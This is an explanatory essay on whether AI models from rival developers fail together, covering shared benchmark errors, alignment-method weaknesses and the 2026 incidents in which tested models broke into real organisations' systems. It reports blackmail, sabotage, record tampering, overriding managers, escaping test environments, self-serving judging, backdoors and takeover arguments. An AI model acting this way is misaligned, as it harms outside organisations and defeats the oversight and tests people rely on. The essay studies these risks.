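Exam questions have known answers, which models may have seen in training. Forecasts of real events seem to offer a cleaner test. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, all of which their makers have since replaced. A model's error was its stated probability minus the outcome, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, those of GPT-4o and Gemini 0.75, and those of Claude and Gemini 0.74. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 a perfect one.)

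By the usual formula, $k$ equally good forecasters whose errors have correlation $\rho$ are equivalent to $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$ independent ones. At the average correlation of 0.77, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters (Spiro gives 1.3).

The events had already happened when Spiro ran the test, so the models might have learned some outcomes in training. He flagged a question as probably leaked if all three models answered it correctly with more than 95% confidence, which was true of 27.1% of the questions. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78, slightly higher than with them, so obvious leaks do not explain the result. The filter would miss an outcome that only one model had learned, or that all three had learned but gave with less confidence.

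A more serious problem is that both errors are measured against the same outcome. Suppose that half of the events happen, and that two forecasters pick probabilities between 0 and 1 at random, independently of the questions and each other. Both tend to be too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't. Their errors have a correlation of 0.75, close to the AI models' 0.77. The models forecast better than chance, so they were not guessing like this, but the example shows that their correlation is weak evidence that they reason alike.

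Spiro contrasts his figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from a 2014 study, not from people who answered these questions. Applying the same calculation to individual Metaculus forecasters' predictions would make a fairer comparison.

### What could make rival models alike

The most obvious possible cause of shared mistakes is overlapping data, since all the major developers train on large parts of the public internet. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows mathematically how a single dataset can give every model the same blind spot. Suppose that one person in 1,000 belongs to a group that needs different treatment, and that a dataset describes 1,000 random people. The chance that it includes nobody from the group is $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%. If five developers train on this dataset, there is a 37% chance that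 none of them has any evidence about the group, compared with 0.7% if each collected its own 1,000 records. Retraining on the same data from a new random starting point would not supply the missing information. It helps only when the error comes from chance events in the training process.

Spiro found weak evidence that models absorb errors from human writing. The models most overestimated the chance of a yes in largely the same subjects as Metaculus forecasters had before ChatGPT's release, with a correlation of 0.87. But the correlation covers only five subject areas and narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

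Similar architecture may also lead models to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues measured its effect among models listed on HuggingFace, but many of these are adaptations of others on the list, so a shared architecture can also mean shared training. Their comparison also could not detect the effect of anything that all the models have in common. If nearly all of them use some version of the transformer, the standard network design, any errors it causes will raise agreement for every pair and leave no difference to measure. Errors that come from web pages every developer collects would go undetected for the same reason.

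Developers also fine-tune their models in similar ways to make them helpful to users. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reviews research on why models give less varied answers than their training data would allow, and names fine-tuning as the most consistently identified cause. That research mostly concerns variety within one model's answers. Fine-tuning could make two models each more repetitive without making them more alike, unless their developers reward the same things.

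Finally, some models may learn from their rivals' outputs, a form of distillation. A model that imitates another's answers will pick up some of the wrong ones. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found a less obvious way for one model to pick up another's traits, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment. The researchers told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers, which contained no reference to cats, and the student sometimes came to prefer cats too.

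In the original experiments, this worked reliably only if teacher and student had the same base model, the network that developers adapt into a finished product. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the explanation. Two copies of a base model start with identical internal settings. Giving the teacher a trait shifts its settings, and training the student to imitate the teacher, even on unrelated material, moves the student's settings in a similar direction. The theory does not predict this if the student started with different settings.

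Later work suggests that the condition is a matter of degree. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) shows that a student can get better at counting letters by learning from a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions. However, a student from another model family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model trained on one million number sequences from another Qwen model that preferred cats named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers. A Llama model trained on the same sequences named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000.

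Tang and colleagues found transfer even between small models that differed in starting settings, training data, size or architecture, though it was much weaker and less common than when teacher and student were the same model. With the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any in the control group, typically by 35 percentage points. With different architectures, 14% did, typically by 2.5 points.

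Leading developers generally build their own base models. Subliminal learning is therefore more likely to pass traits between one company's successive models, or between products that several firms build on the same open model, than between rivals' flagship models. Ordinary text may pass traits between rivals' models more easily. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work in which hidden preferences spread between model families this way.

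None of this shows how much each cause contributes to the shared errors on leaderboards. Kim and colleagues knew which company made each model but not what data it was trained on, and the effect of sharing a company combines the effects of sharing data, methods and earlier models. The characteristics they measured explain between 34% and about 61% of the variation in agreement. Spiro lists overlapping data, fine-tuning and architecture as possible explanations but does not try to separate them.

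### How much agreement is too much?

Any claim that models agree "too much" compares their observed agreement with a baseline. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the researcher has to choose this baseline and that the choice can determine the answer. (Garg is also an author of the leaderboard study.)

The baselines so far account for each model's accuracy but treat all questions as equally hard. Suppose two models answer 500 easy questions and 500 hard ones, and their errors are independent within each group.

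| Questions | Number | Errors by each model | Errors by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 50 (10%) | 5 |
| Hard | 500 | 250 (50%) | 125 |
| All | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 130 |

Someone who knew only that each model errs 30% of the time would expect both to be wrong on 90 questions, not 130. If the questions have only two options, $\kappa$ is 0.19 instead of zero. The extra shared errors occur because some questions are harder than others. Neither model has influenced the other, and they need not have any training data in common.

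Kim and colleagues avoid part of this problem by looking only at questions that both models missed. But some wrong answers are also more plausible than others. Suppose that when a model errs, it picks the most plausible of three wrong options 75% of the time, the second 15% and the third 10%. Two independent models would then agree on 59.5% of their joint errors, almost exactly the Helm average. The effect could also explain why accurate models agree more. They make few careless errors, so their mistakes may be mostly on questions with a very plausible wrong answer. An error in the answer key would have the same effect, since models that gave the right answer would all be marked wrong for the same choice. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores differences in difficulty and in how close a wrong answer is to the right one.

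Jo and colleagues reanalysed both leaderboards with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives each model an ability $\theta_j$ and each question a difficulty $d_i$ and a sensitivity to ability $a_i$. The chance that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is then

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi(a_i \theta_j + d_i)$$

where $\Phi$ turns any number into a probability, and a higher $d_i$ means an easier question. (To keep track of which mistakes a model makes, the researchers treated every answer option as a separate item.) Whatever correlation remains after this calculation counts as excess. Once they let difficulty vary, most of the excess disappeared, and some pairs went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

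This does not prove that the models are independent, because nobody knows how hard a question truly is. The method infers difficulty from how many models get the question wrong. If all the models have the same blind spot, the questions that expose it will look hard, and the method will attribute the shared failures to difficulty. Shared errors are therefore hardest to detect when the whole field makes them. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, the excess correlation among them was indistinguishable from noise. It reappeared as they added other companies' models. They saw the same thing with simple programs that predict people's incomes, where 40 near-identical programs looked unrelated until the comparison included different kinds.

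Making the baseline more detailed also has no natural stopping point. Jo and colleagues prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of joint failure. For instance, it could assign every question a hidden type that determines exactly which models will fail on it, leaving no correlation to explain. They recommend that researchers decide in advance which kinds of agreement they regard as normal, try several reasonable baselines, and investigate if the results differ.

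Following their own advice, they could not determine whether the Helm models agree too much. They did conclude that some excess agreement among the HuggingFace models is real. Those models form two clusters that appear to reflect who built them and from what, and that match neither overall accuracy nor strength in particular subjects.

The baseline matters less for a risk budget than this dispute might suggest. In the earlier example of uncertain technology, failures would show no excess correlation over a baseline that accounted for whether the technology is sound, but several developers would still be far more likely to fail together than if they were independent. Knight and Leveson likewise held that the reason for a joint failure makes no difference to someone using the programs.

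The reason models make the same mistakes matters for prevention. If they learned the mistakes from the same data, a developer with different data would add some protection, but adding another company's model will help much less if the questions are hard for any system.

### From exam questions to catastrophes

We can't reliably use a correlation from these studies in a risk budget. The 0.19 from the example with easy and hard questions depends on the mix of the two, and nobody knows the corresponding mix of situations that could lead to a catastrophe. The choice of correlation matters because, if two developers each have a 1% risk, a correlation of 0.19 between their failures would make the chance that both fail about 0.2%, twenty times the figure for independence.

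The correlation between models' ordinary errors also may not hold for their rare failures. In the NRC's reactor study, the link between the two reactors was far stronger in severe earthquakes than in weak ones. An average over everyday errors could likewise hide a stronger link between models in rare failures.

Testing cannot easily show that AI systems from different companies fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence between separately written programs at the very low failure rates that safety demands. Suppose two systems each fail once in 10,000 uses. If their failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million uses. To show with 95% confidence that the joint rate is no higher than that, testers would need about 300 million trials without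 a single joint failure. AI developers can run many automated tests, but they cannot realistically recreate catastrophic conditions hundreds of millions of times.

Leaderboards also give every model the same questions, whereas in actual use rival models do different work for different customers. A wrong answer leads to disaster only if someone acts on it and other safeguards fail. Joint catastrophes could therefore be rarer than joint errors. But a new situation or a widely copied attack could affect every developer's models at once, as an earthquake affects every reactor on a site.

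A catastrophe may also involve a different kind of failure from a wrong exam answer. Most wrong answers reflect missing knowledge or faulty reasoning, which further progress may correct. A catastrophe could come from a very capable model that can correctly describe what its developers want but does something else. Whether several companies' models would do this together depends less on their exam results than on whether the companies' alignment methods, the techniques meant to make models behave as intended, share weaknesses.

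## Alignment methods that fail under the same conditions

A language model that has only learned to predict text is often erratic and bad at following instructions, and developers use alignment methods to correct this. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge the model's answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their judgments, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI system does some or all of the judging, following principles written by people.

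In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) call RLHF a default part of many developers' training. Outsiders know less about which developers use the other methods. For instance, OpenAI has not made clear whether it trains its models with RLAIF.

### Several layers of protection

No known method guarantees that a model is safe, so developers combine several. Engineers call this defence in depth, meaning that an accident happens only if all of a system's protections fail. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) finds versions of the idea in nuclear power, aviation and chemical plants. OpenAI lists it as a core principle of its safety work, and Google DeepMind draws on it in its plans against misuse.

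Dung and Mai illustrate the appeal of combining alignment techniques by comparing one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time, where any one of the ten is enough to keep the system safe. If the ten fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 1 in 10 billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, and the developer would have done better with the single technique.

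Real layers probably fall somewhere in between, like the five developers that relied on an uncertain technology. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some condition holds under which each of three layers independently has a 50% chance of failing, and that otherwise none of them fails. Each layer then has a 5% chance of failure overall. Someone who assumed the layers were independent would put the chance of all three failing at 1 in 8,000, but it is actually 1 in 80.

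There is some experimental evidence that layers fail together. Dung and Mai cite work by Hubinger and colleagues on a model with a "backdoor", bad behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. RLHF, further training on examples of good conduct, and training against adversarial prompts could fail to remove it even when combined. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of stacked safeguards in which every pair the researchers could compare tended to fail together, though they could not identify the cause. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) expects similar models to fail together when they write, protect and test the same software.

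### Seven techniques and seven conditions

Dung and Mai asked which alignment techniques would fail under the same conditions. They first posted their analysis in 2025 and presented it at a conference on safe and ethical AI in 2026. Besides RLHF and RLAIF, it covers five techniques:

- **Weak-to-strong generalisation** trains a capable model on the judgments of a weaker supervisor, in the hope that the model will outperform its teacher.
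- **Debate** has two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and rewards the winner.
- **Iterated amplification** has a person break a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, then trains those systems on the combined result and repeats the process.
- **Representation engineering** looks for patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or suppresses them.
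- **Scientist AI** is a proposal for a system that explains observations and answers questions but pursues no goals of its own.

The table gives the seven conditions and the techniques that each could defeat, according to Dung and Mai's own summary table.

| Condition | Could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, amplification | Debate |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
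| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

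Dung and Mai reached each verdict by asking what the technique relies on. RLHF needs people who can tell good answers from bad ones, so it should fail once a model's work is too advanced for them to judge. But because only humans give the feedback, the model has no second AI system to collude with. RLAIF does have a second system. As far as they know, it has not yet worked when the AI judge is much weaker than the model it judges, so a large jump in capability between generations could make it fail. Representation engineering might prevent the broad misbehaviour that follows narrow training, because other researchers have linked that misbehaviour to patterns inside the model.

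In their table, Dung and Mai credit debate with exposing models that only pretend to be aligned, because under idealised assumptions the honest side can win. That presumably requires the debaters to oppose each other. The same table lists collusion as a weakness of debate, so if the debaters collude, debate may also fail to expose these models.

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are cheap and fit easily into companies' existing training. They also share five of the seven weaknesses, so combining all three gives much less protection than the number of methods suggests. Adding representation engineering leaves two conditions that could defeat every method at once, early pretence and dangerous generalisation. Adding debate as well leaves only dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering, although as far as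 they know, nobody has yet built debate into the training of a leading model.

Scientist AI has the fewest weaknesses in the table, one definite and two unclear. According to Dung and Mai, the definite one is that such systems will probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. They doubt that private companies would accept this when they risk falling behind. Competition may therefore also make developers more alike by discouraging methods that would fail under different conditions.

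The table rests on argument, and nobody has measured how often these techniques fail under these conditions. A technique counts as vulnerable if it has a "non-negligible chance" of failing, which could mean 2% or 90%, so the number of weaknesses does not measure risk. Dung and Mai call the analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". They deliberately looked for conditions that might affect many techniques and left out weaknesses peculiar to one, so the overlap looks larger than it would in a full list. They also considered only methods that shape the model itself, leaving out monitoring and safety testing, which may fail under other conditions.

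Dung and Mai's table is more favourable than their text in three places. They write that extreme capabilities could defeat Scientist AI, and that iterated amplification may be prone to both pretence and collusion. If the text is right, amplification has four weaknesses, twice as many as representation engineering, which would undercut their case for amplification as one of the two techniques with the fewest weaknesses. The overlap among RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation doesn't depend on these entries.

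### From one developer's layers to several developers

Dung and Mai compare techniques that one developer might stack. One can infer that rival developers using the same techniques would also fail together, but Dung and Mai do not test this. In the example with three layers, each developer has a 1 in 80 chance of losing all its protection. If a second developer uses the same layers and the awkward condition affects both, the chance that both lose all protection is 1 in 640, compared with 1 in 6,400 if their failures were independent. The chance rises to 1 in 80 if the second developer's layers fail exactly when the first's do.

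Whether an alignment method that fails at one developer will also fail at others depends on what causes the failure. If people cannot reliably judge advanced work, this would affect every developer that relies on their judgment. Models at every developer might also pretend to be aligned from early on, if the pretence arises from the kind of training they all use. But a sudden jump in capability, or accidental training on bad data, might happen at only one company. Developers also write different principles and instruct their human raters differently, so the same technique could fail at one company and work at another.

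### The same test for every developer's model

Researchers can look for shared weaknesses more directly by putting different companies' models in the same situation. In 2025 Anthropic published a study of agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent acts against the people it works for. It tested models from across the industry in fictional scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. In the murder scenario, an executive who has ordered the model's shutdown is trapped in a failing server room, and the model can cancel the emergency call that would save him.

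*From 8B to Frontier*, a LessWrong post, reports a later rerun with 22 models from nine developers and 100 runs per condition. Among the older models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 resorted to blackmail in 91% of runs and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in 99%. Anthropic had earlier reported 96% for Claude Opus 4. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 never resorted to blackmail, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 95% of runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 99%. A failing shared by several companies' models can therefore disappear from some of them within a generation or so.

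The zero scores may understate the risk. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also scored zero, recognised the scenario as a test, and a commenter on the post suggests that this awareness explains the low rates. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment in which researchers suppressed a model's internal signs of knowing it was being tested, and its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7%. If models from two companies have learned to recognise a well-known test, both companies' risk estimates will be too low for the same reason.

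Lynch and colleagues, several of them from Anthropic, wrote new scenarios for models from six developers. In one, managers at a fictional laboratory overrule an AI agent's objection to an experiment on another model. In another, the founder of a failing company asks an agent to tidy up records that show a suspicious payment to himself. In a third, an agent receives evidence that its company is misreporting a safety result. The table shows how many of 20 runs ended in each kind of misconduct, for one model per developer.

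| Model | Secretly sabotaged the experiment | Openly blocked or changed it | Tampered with company records | Leaked confidential information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 | 19 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 | 0 |

Whether the developers share a weakness depends on how narrowly one defines it. Gemini 3.1 Pro committed almost all of the secret sabotage, but all twelve models that faced this scenario interfered with the experiment without permission in at least two runs. No model was the worst in every respect. Gemini tampered with records less often than most of its rivals, while Grok tampered with them almost every time but rarely interfered with the experiment. Models from the same company also differed. Gemini 3 Flash tampered in 13 runs, and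 its successor, 3.5 Flash, in none.

Lynch and colleagues warn that the comparison is not neutral, because they found the scenarios by searching for failures and adjusting the details against particular models. For the experiment, these were mainly Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model with a low rate might have a similar weakness that a different version of the scenario would reveal.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tested 13 leading models and also found that their behaviour was uneven. Their scores for hazardous knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters ranged only from 0.58 to 0.74, probably because the models had learned it from similar text. Scores for sabotage and deliberate underperformance were low on average but varied much more widely, so models with similar dangerous knowledge can still behave differently.

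Tests like these measure how often each model fails, but they give little evidence about whether models fail together. Two models that each tamper with records half the time might do so in the same situations or in different ones, and repeating one scenario 20 times cannot distinguish these cases. Researchers would need to run every model through the same large, varied set of scenarios and check which scenarios make several models fail. Lynch and colleagues call for fixed, shared scenarios as a next step.

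Even a strong pattern of joint failure would not show its cause, just as shared errors on leaderboards do not, because the scenario itself might cause any capable system to behave this way. Uneven results do not prove independence either, because most of the conditions in Dung and Mai's table concern more capable models. Methods that produce different conduct today could still fail together when people can no longer judge a model's work.

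### Is it safer for developers to be alike?

Some people who worry about extinction from AI are glad that the leading companies build similar systems. If four companies follow the same approach, humanity is in danger only if that approach is deadly, whereas if they follow four different ones, any of the four could be. Researchers can also concentrate on one kind of system, and what they learn about one company's models helps make the others' safer. On this view, a company with an unusual approach can add more risk than a more advanced rival that uses the common one.

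If everyone's system has the same flaw, no sound system remains to detect, contain or replace the failed ones. In *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, a post from the time of GPT-3, and in the discussion beneath it, Evan Hubinger argues that advanced AI systems will probably be either all aligned or all misaligned. Misaligned systems with similar goals could wait for the best moment and act together, and the damage would probably be irreparable. Fear of replacement would give them little reason to act early, because any replacement would probably share their goals. People might therefore never get a smaller disaster as a warning. One benefit of similarity, according to Hubinger, is that people would never have to bargain with a misaligned AI while also relying on an aligned one.

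A commenter doubts that similar systems would behave so uniformly. Companies might use the same algorithms but fine-tune models on different data for different tasks, which could affect whether they are aligned. The commenter points out that humans are built alike and still fail to cooperate, and also expects some systems to attempt deception before they are good at it, which would warn people. Hubinger answers that fine-tuning mostly tells a general system what to do and is unlikely to change whether it is aligned, though neither of them had systems like today's to test this on.

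Other writers think that different AI systems could keep one another in check. *Preventing the apocalypse with power distribution theory* assumes that a catastrophe would require more than half of the systems to turn harmful and hide it from the rest. *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (King's College London, 2026) describes a paper with a similar proposal, in which researchers gave AI systems different values and tried to push them towards extreme positions in discussion. Openly available models were easier to influence than commercial ones and expressed a wider range of views, which the researchers regard as a source of resilience. But changing another system's opinion in a conversation is much easier than stopping it once it controls something important.

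Whether it is safer for developers to share an alignment approach or use different ones depends on how many systems must fail to cause a catastrophe. As with the five developers at 1% each, sharing is safer if one failure is enough, and diversity is safer if it takes several. Suppose any approach has a 10% chance of a fatal flaw. If four developers share an approach, there is a 10% chance that all four systems are flawed. If they use four unrelated approaches, the chance that at least one is flawed rises to 34%, but the chance that three or more are flawed is below 0.4%.

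If the sound systems can sometimes contain a lone failure but never two or more, then with the same numbers they would have to succeed about 84% of the time before four different approaches became safer than one. If concentrating research on one approach halved its chance of a fatal flaw to 5%, sharing that approach would be slightly safer even if the sound systems contained every lone failure, because two or more of the four different approaches would still be flawed 5.2% of the time. These calculations favour diversity by assuming that the different approaches fail independently, which is unlikely while every leading company relies on deep learning.

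Nobody has measured how well sound systems could contain a flawed one, but some evidence exists on whether they would notice it. Lynch and colleagues asked AI judges whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. In every transcript, a Claude model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct answer was no. The researchers told the judges that transcripts with this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models. Five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of cases, while models from four other developers did so in 1% to 14%. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%, which shows the warning had influenced its answers.

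Here a judge from another company would have been much more reliable. But Lynch and colleagues chose refusals on subjects that Claude models tend to be sensitive to, so other companies' models may be just as unreliable on subjects they are more sensitive to. Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, also points out in *Scaling sameness* that when several AI systems fail in the same way, an overseer may see only that they all agree.

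Detection would help little if a flawed system could do irreversible harm before anyone responded. People who expect this have reason to prefer that developers use similar approaches, as long as the shared approach is no more dangerous than the alternatives. The case for different approaches is stronger if failures unfold slowly enough for other systems to help. The commenter on Hubinger's post adds that people should always specify what they mean by "similar". Developers could share a basic design, which lets safety research carry over, and still check their models with methods and judges that fail under different conditions.

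## One testing contractor and four AI developers in 2026

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could carry out cyberattacks, and hire outside firms to run some of the tests. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all used Irregular, an Israeli startup with a few dozen employees. During Irregular's tests, models from all four companies broke into the computer systems of real organisations.

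A typical test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. The models run without some of their usual safeguards so that testers can measure their full abilities. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were told that they had no internet access, but the test machines were online.

### How the incidents came to light

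In July, OpenAI agents escaped from the separate environment they were running in and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found three incidents across six runs. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two organisations it initially reached had noticed anything.

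The other developers learned of their incidents from Irregular. OpenAI (2026) says Irregular warned it on 29 July. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that Meta also heard from Irregular. Google knew in July too but said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal approached it in September. Willison (2026), a blogger who logs such cases, quotes the newspaper as reporting that Google stayed silent because the model had done no harm and had stopped as soon as it determined that a target was real.

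| Developer | What its models did to outside systems | How the developer found out | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Broke into several organisations, copied data, and published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems ran | Its own review | 30 July |
| OpenAI | Broke into a website and used credentials it found there | From Irregular | 4 August |
| Meta | Broke into one company | From Irregular | 5 August |
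| Google | Broke into three companies' systems | From Irregular | 18 September |

Constantin (2026) reported on 19 September, in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, that Irregular regarded all four companies' breaches as the same issue. She dates the incidents to May, when Google's happened, but Anthropic's July report put its earliest in April. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts its first search had missed, so Irregular's tests had been going wrong since at least then. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

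The companies also explain the fault differently. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and says neither knew about the open connection. Meta blames a misconfiguration by Irregular. In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, attributed the fault to human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He said that, because of a misunderstanding, isolation controls had not been in place as intended. He had given few technical details by then, so it remains unclear who misunderstood whom.

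### One issue or many incidents?

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, traces the problem to a single test scenario and describes the cases as "not materially separate incidents". The scenario's fictional target company happened to share its name with a real website. When some models had trouble reaching the simulated company, they attacked the real website.

This matches one of Anthropic's incidents and what OpenAI and Meta reported. But Anthropic's first three incidents each involved a different scenario. A coincidence of names cannot explain the malicious package, or the model that scanned roughly 9,000 outside targets before breaking into one. All the incidents did, however, involve the open internet connection.

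The computer scientist Alan Woodward objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." He is right about the harm, because every organisation that a model broke into had its own damage to repair. But Irregular's way of counting is more useful for estimating how often such conditions arise.

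Public records of AI incidents also count them in different ways. The OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) puts the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases in one entry, while the AI Incident Database has an entry for the companies that Anthropic's models compromised. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security executive counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that the four developers disclosed between July and October, including many unrelated to Irregular. Adding up the companies' reports can count one victim several times, because models from different developers attacked the same real website.

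### What a ledger would have shown

Suppose that a regulator records one breach at each of four developers in a year. (The real numbers are messier, since Anthropic alone had four incidents.) If the regulator treats the breaches as unrelated, its best estimate is that each developer has one failure of its own per year. If it learns that all four breaches came from the contractor, it has to count one failure by the contractor and none by the developers themselves in four developer-years.

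| | Four separate causes | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer's own failures per year | 1 | 0 |
| The contractor's failures per year | none recorded | 1 |
| Expected breaches next year | 4 | 4 |
| Chance of a year without any breach | 2% | 37% |
| Chance that all four developers have a breach | 16% | 63% |

These figures assume that failures occur at random at the estimated rates, that a fault at the contractor affects every client, and that nobody repairs anything. As with the five developers at 1% each, a shared cause changes the spread of outcomes but not the expected total.

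The estimate of zero deserves little confidence. Even if a developer's own failure rate were 0.75 per year, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no failures in four developer-years. The estimate also leaves out the developers' responsibility for checking their contractor. Anthropic concedes that both it and Irregular could have tested the connections beforehand and watched the logs in real time. A better record would list the contractor separately and note whether each developer had checked the contractor's work.

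A shared cause also changes the remedy. A regulator who saw four separate failures might order four investigations, but one repair at Irregular would protect all its clients. Lahav said the repair was simple and took less than a day. Because the cause is shared, the regulator should also ask who else was exposed. According to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Irregular declined in early August to say whether the fault had affected any other clients, and Google came forward six weeks later.

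### Two incidents with other causes

In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, not through a connection someone had left open. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not realise what had happened until Hugging Face disclosed that unknown AI models had hacked it. The breach therefore counts as OpenAI's own failure. Together, the four developers then have one failure of their own in four developer-years. OpenAI's beta factor is 0.5, but it is based on only two events, which are far too few to rely on.

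Some early coverage missed this distinction. The Next Web (2026) described the summer's breaches as a story about a single point of failure and included the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI says was separate. But the Hugging Face breach did help expose the fault at Irregular, which might otherwise have stayed hidden for longer. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records, and Anthropic's findings led Irregular to warn the others.

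The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident between 25 and 28 July, while testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. It had deliberately given the models internet access so they could fetch tools as a human attacker would. AISI found 19 cases across 122 attempts in which models took unauthorised action on the live internet. In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented online identities to try to persuade volunteer programmers to accept malicious code. These efforts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

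AISI's incident also had a shared cause, because models from two developers ran in the same setup without clear instructions on how they could use the internet. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. One company's model had given another's an opportunity it would not otherwise have had, and a list of each developer's risks considered separately would leave out this interaction.

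### Supplier failure or warning about the models?

An open connection allowed the models to attack real systems, but they rarely did. Irregular says it happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. But testing a model before release takes thousands of simulations. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, 5,000 independent simulations would have a 39% chance of producing at least one incident.

The models that did attack real systems behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real:

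- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing its package on the real internet would be a real attack, then talked itself into believing that it was in a simulation.
- An unreleased Anthropic research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.
- Google's Gemini did the same in all three of its cases, according to Google.

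This is a poor basis for ranking the developers, because the models faced different situations and each company was describing its own model. When Anthropic reran its research model from various points in the incident, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

Constantin mainly blames the supplier for the affair, because a model that attacks what it believes is part of an exercise is doing what it was asked to do. Irregular likewise thinks the incident shows nothing notable about any particular model, since the website lacked basic protection and most frontier models could have broken into it. In July Anthropic similarly described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

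By September Anthropic had come to think that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs, and that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When its researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make the internet look more obviously real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulation of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

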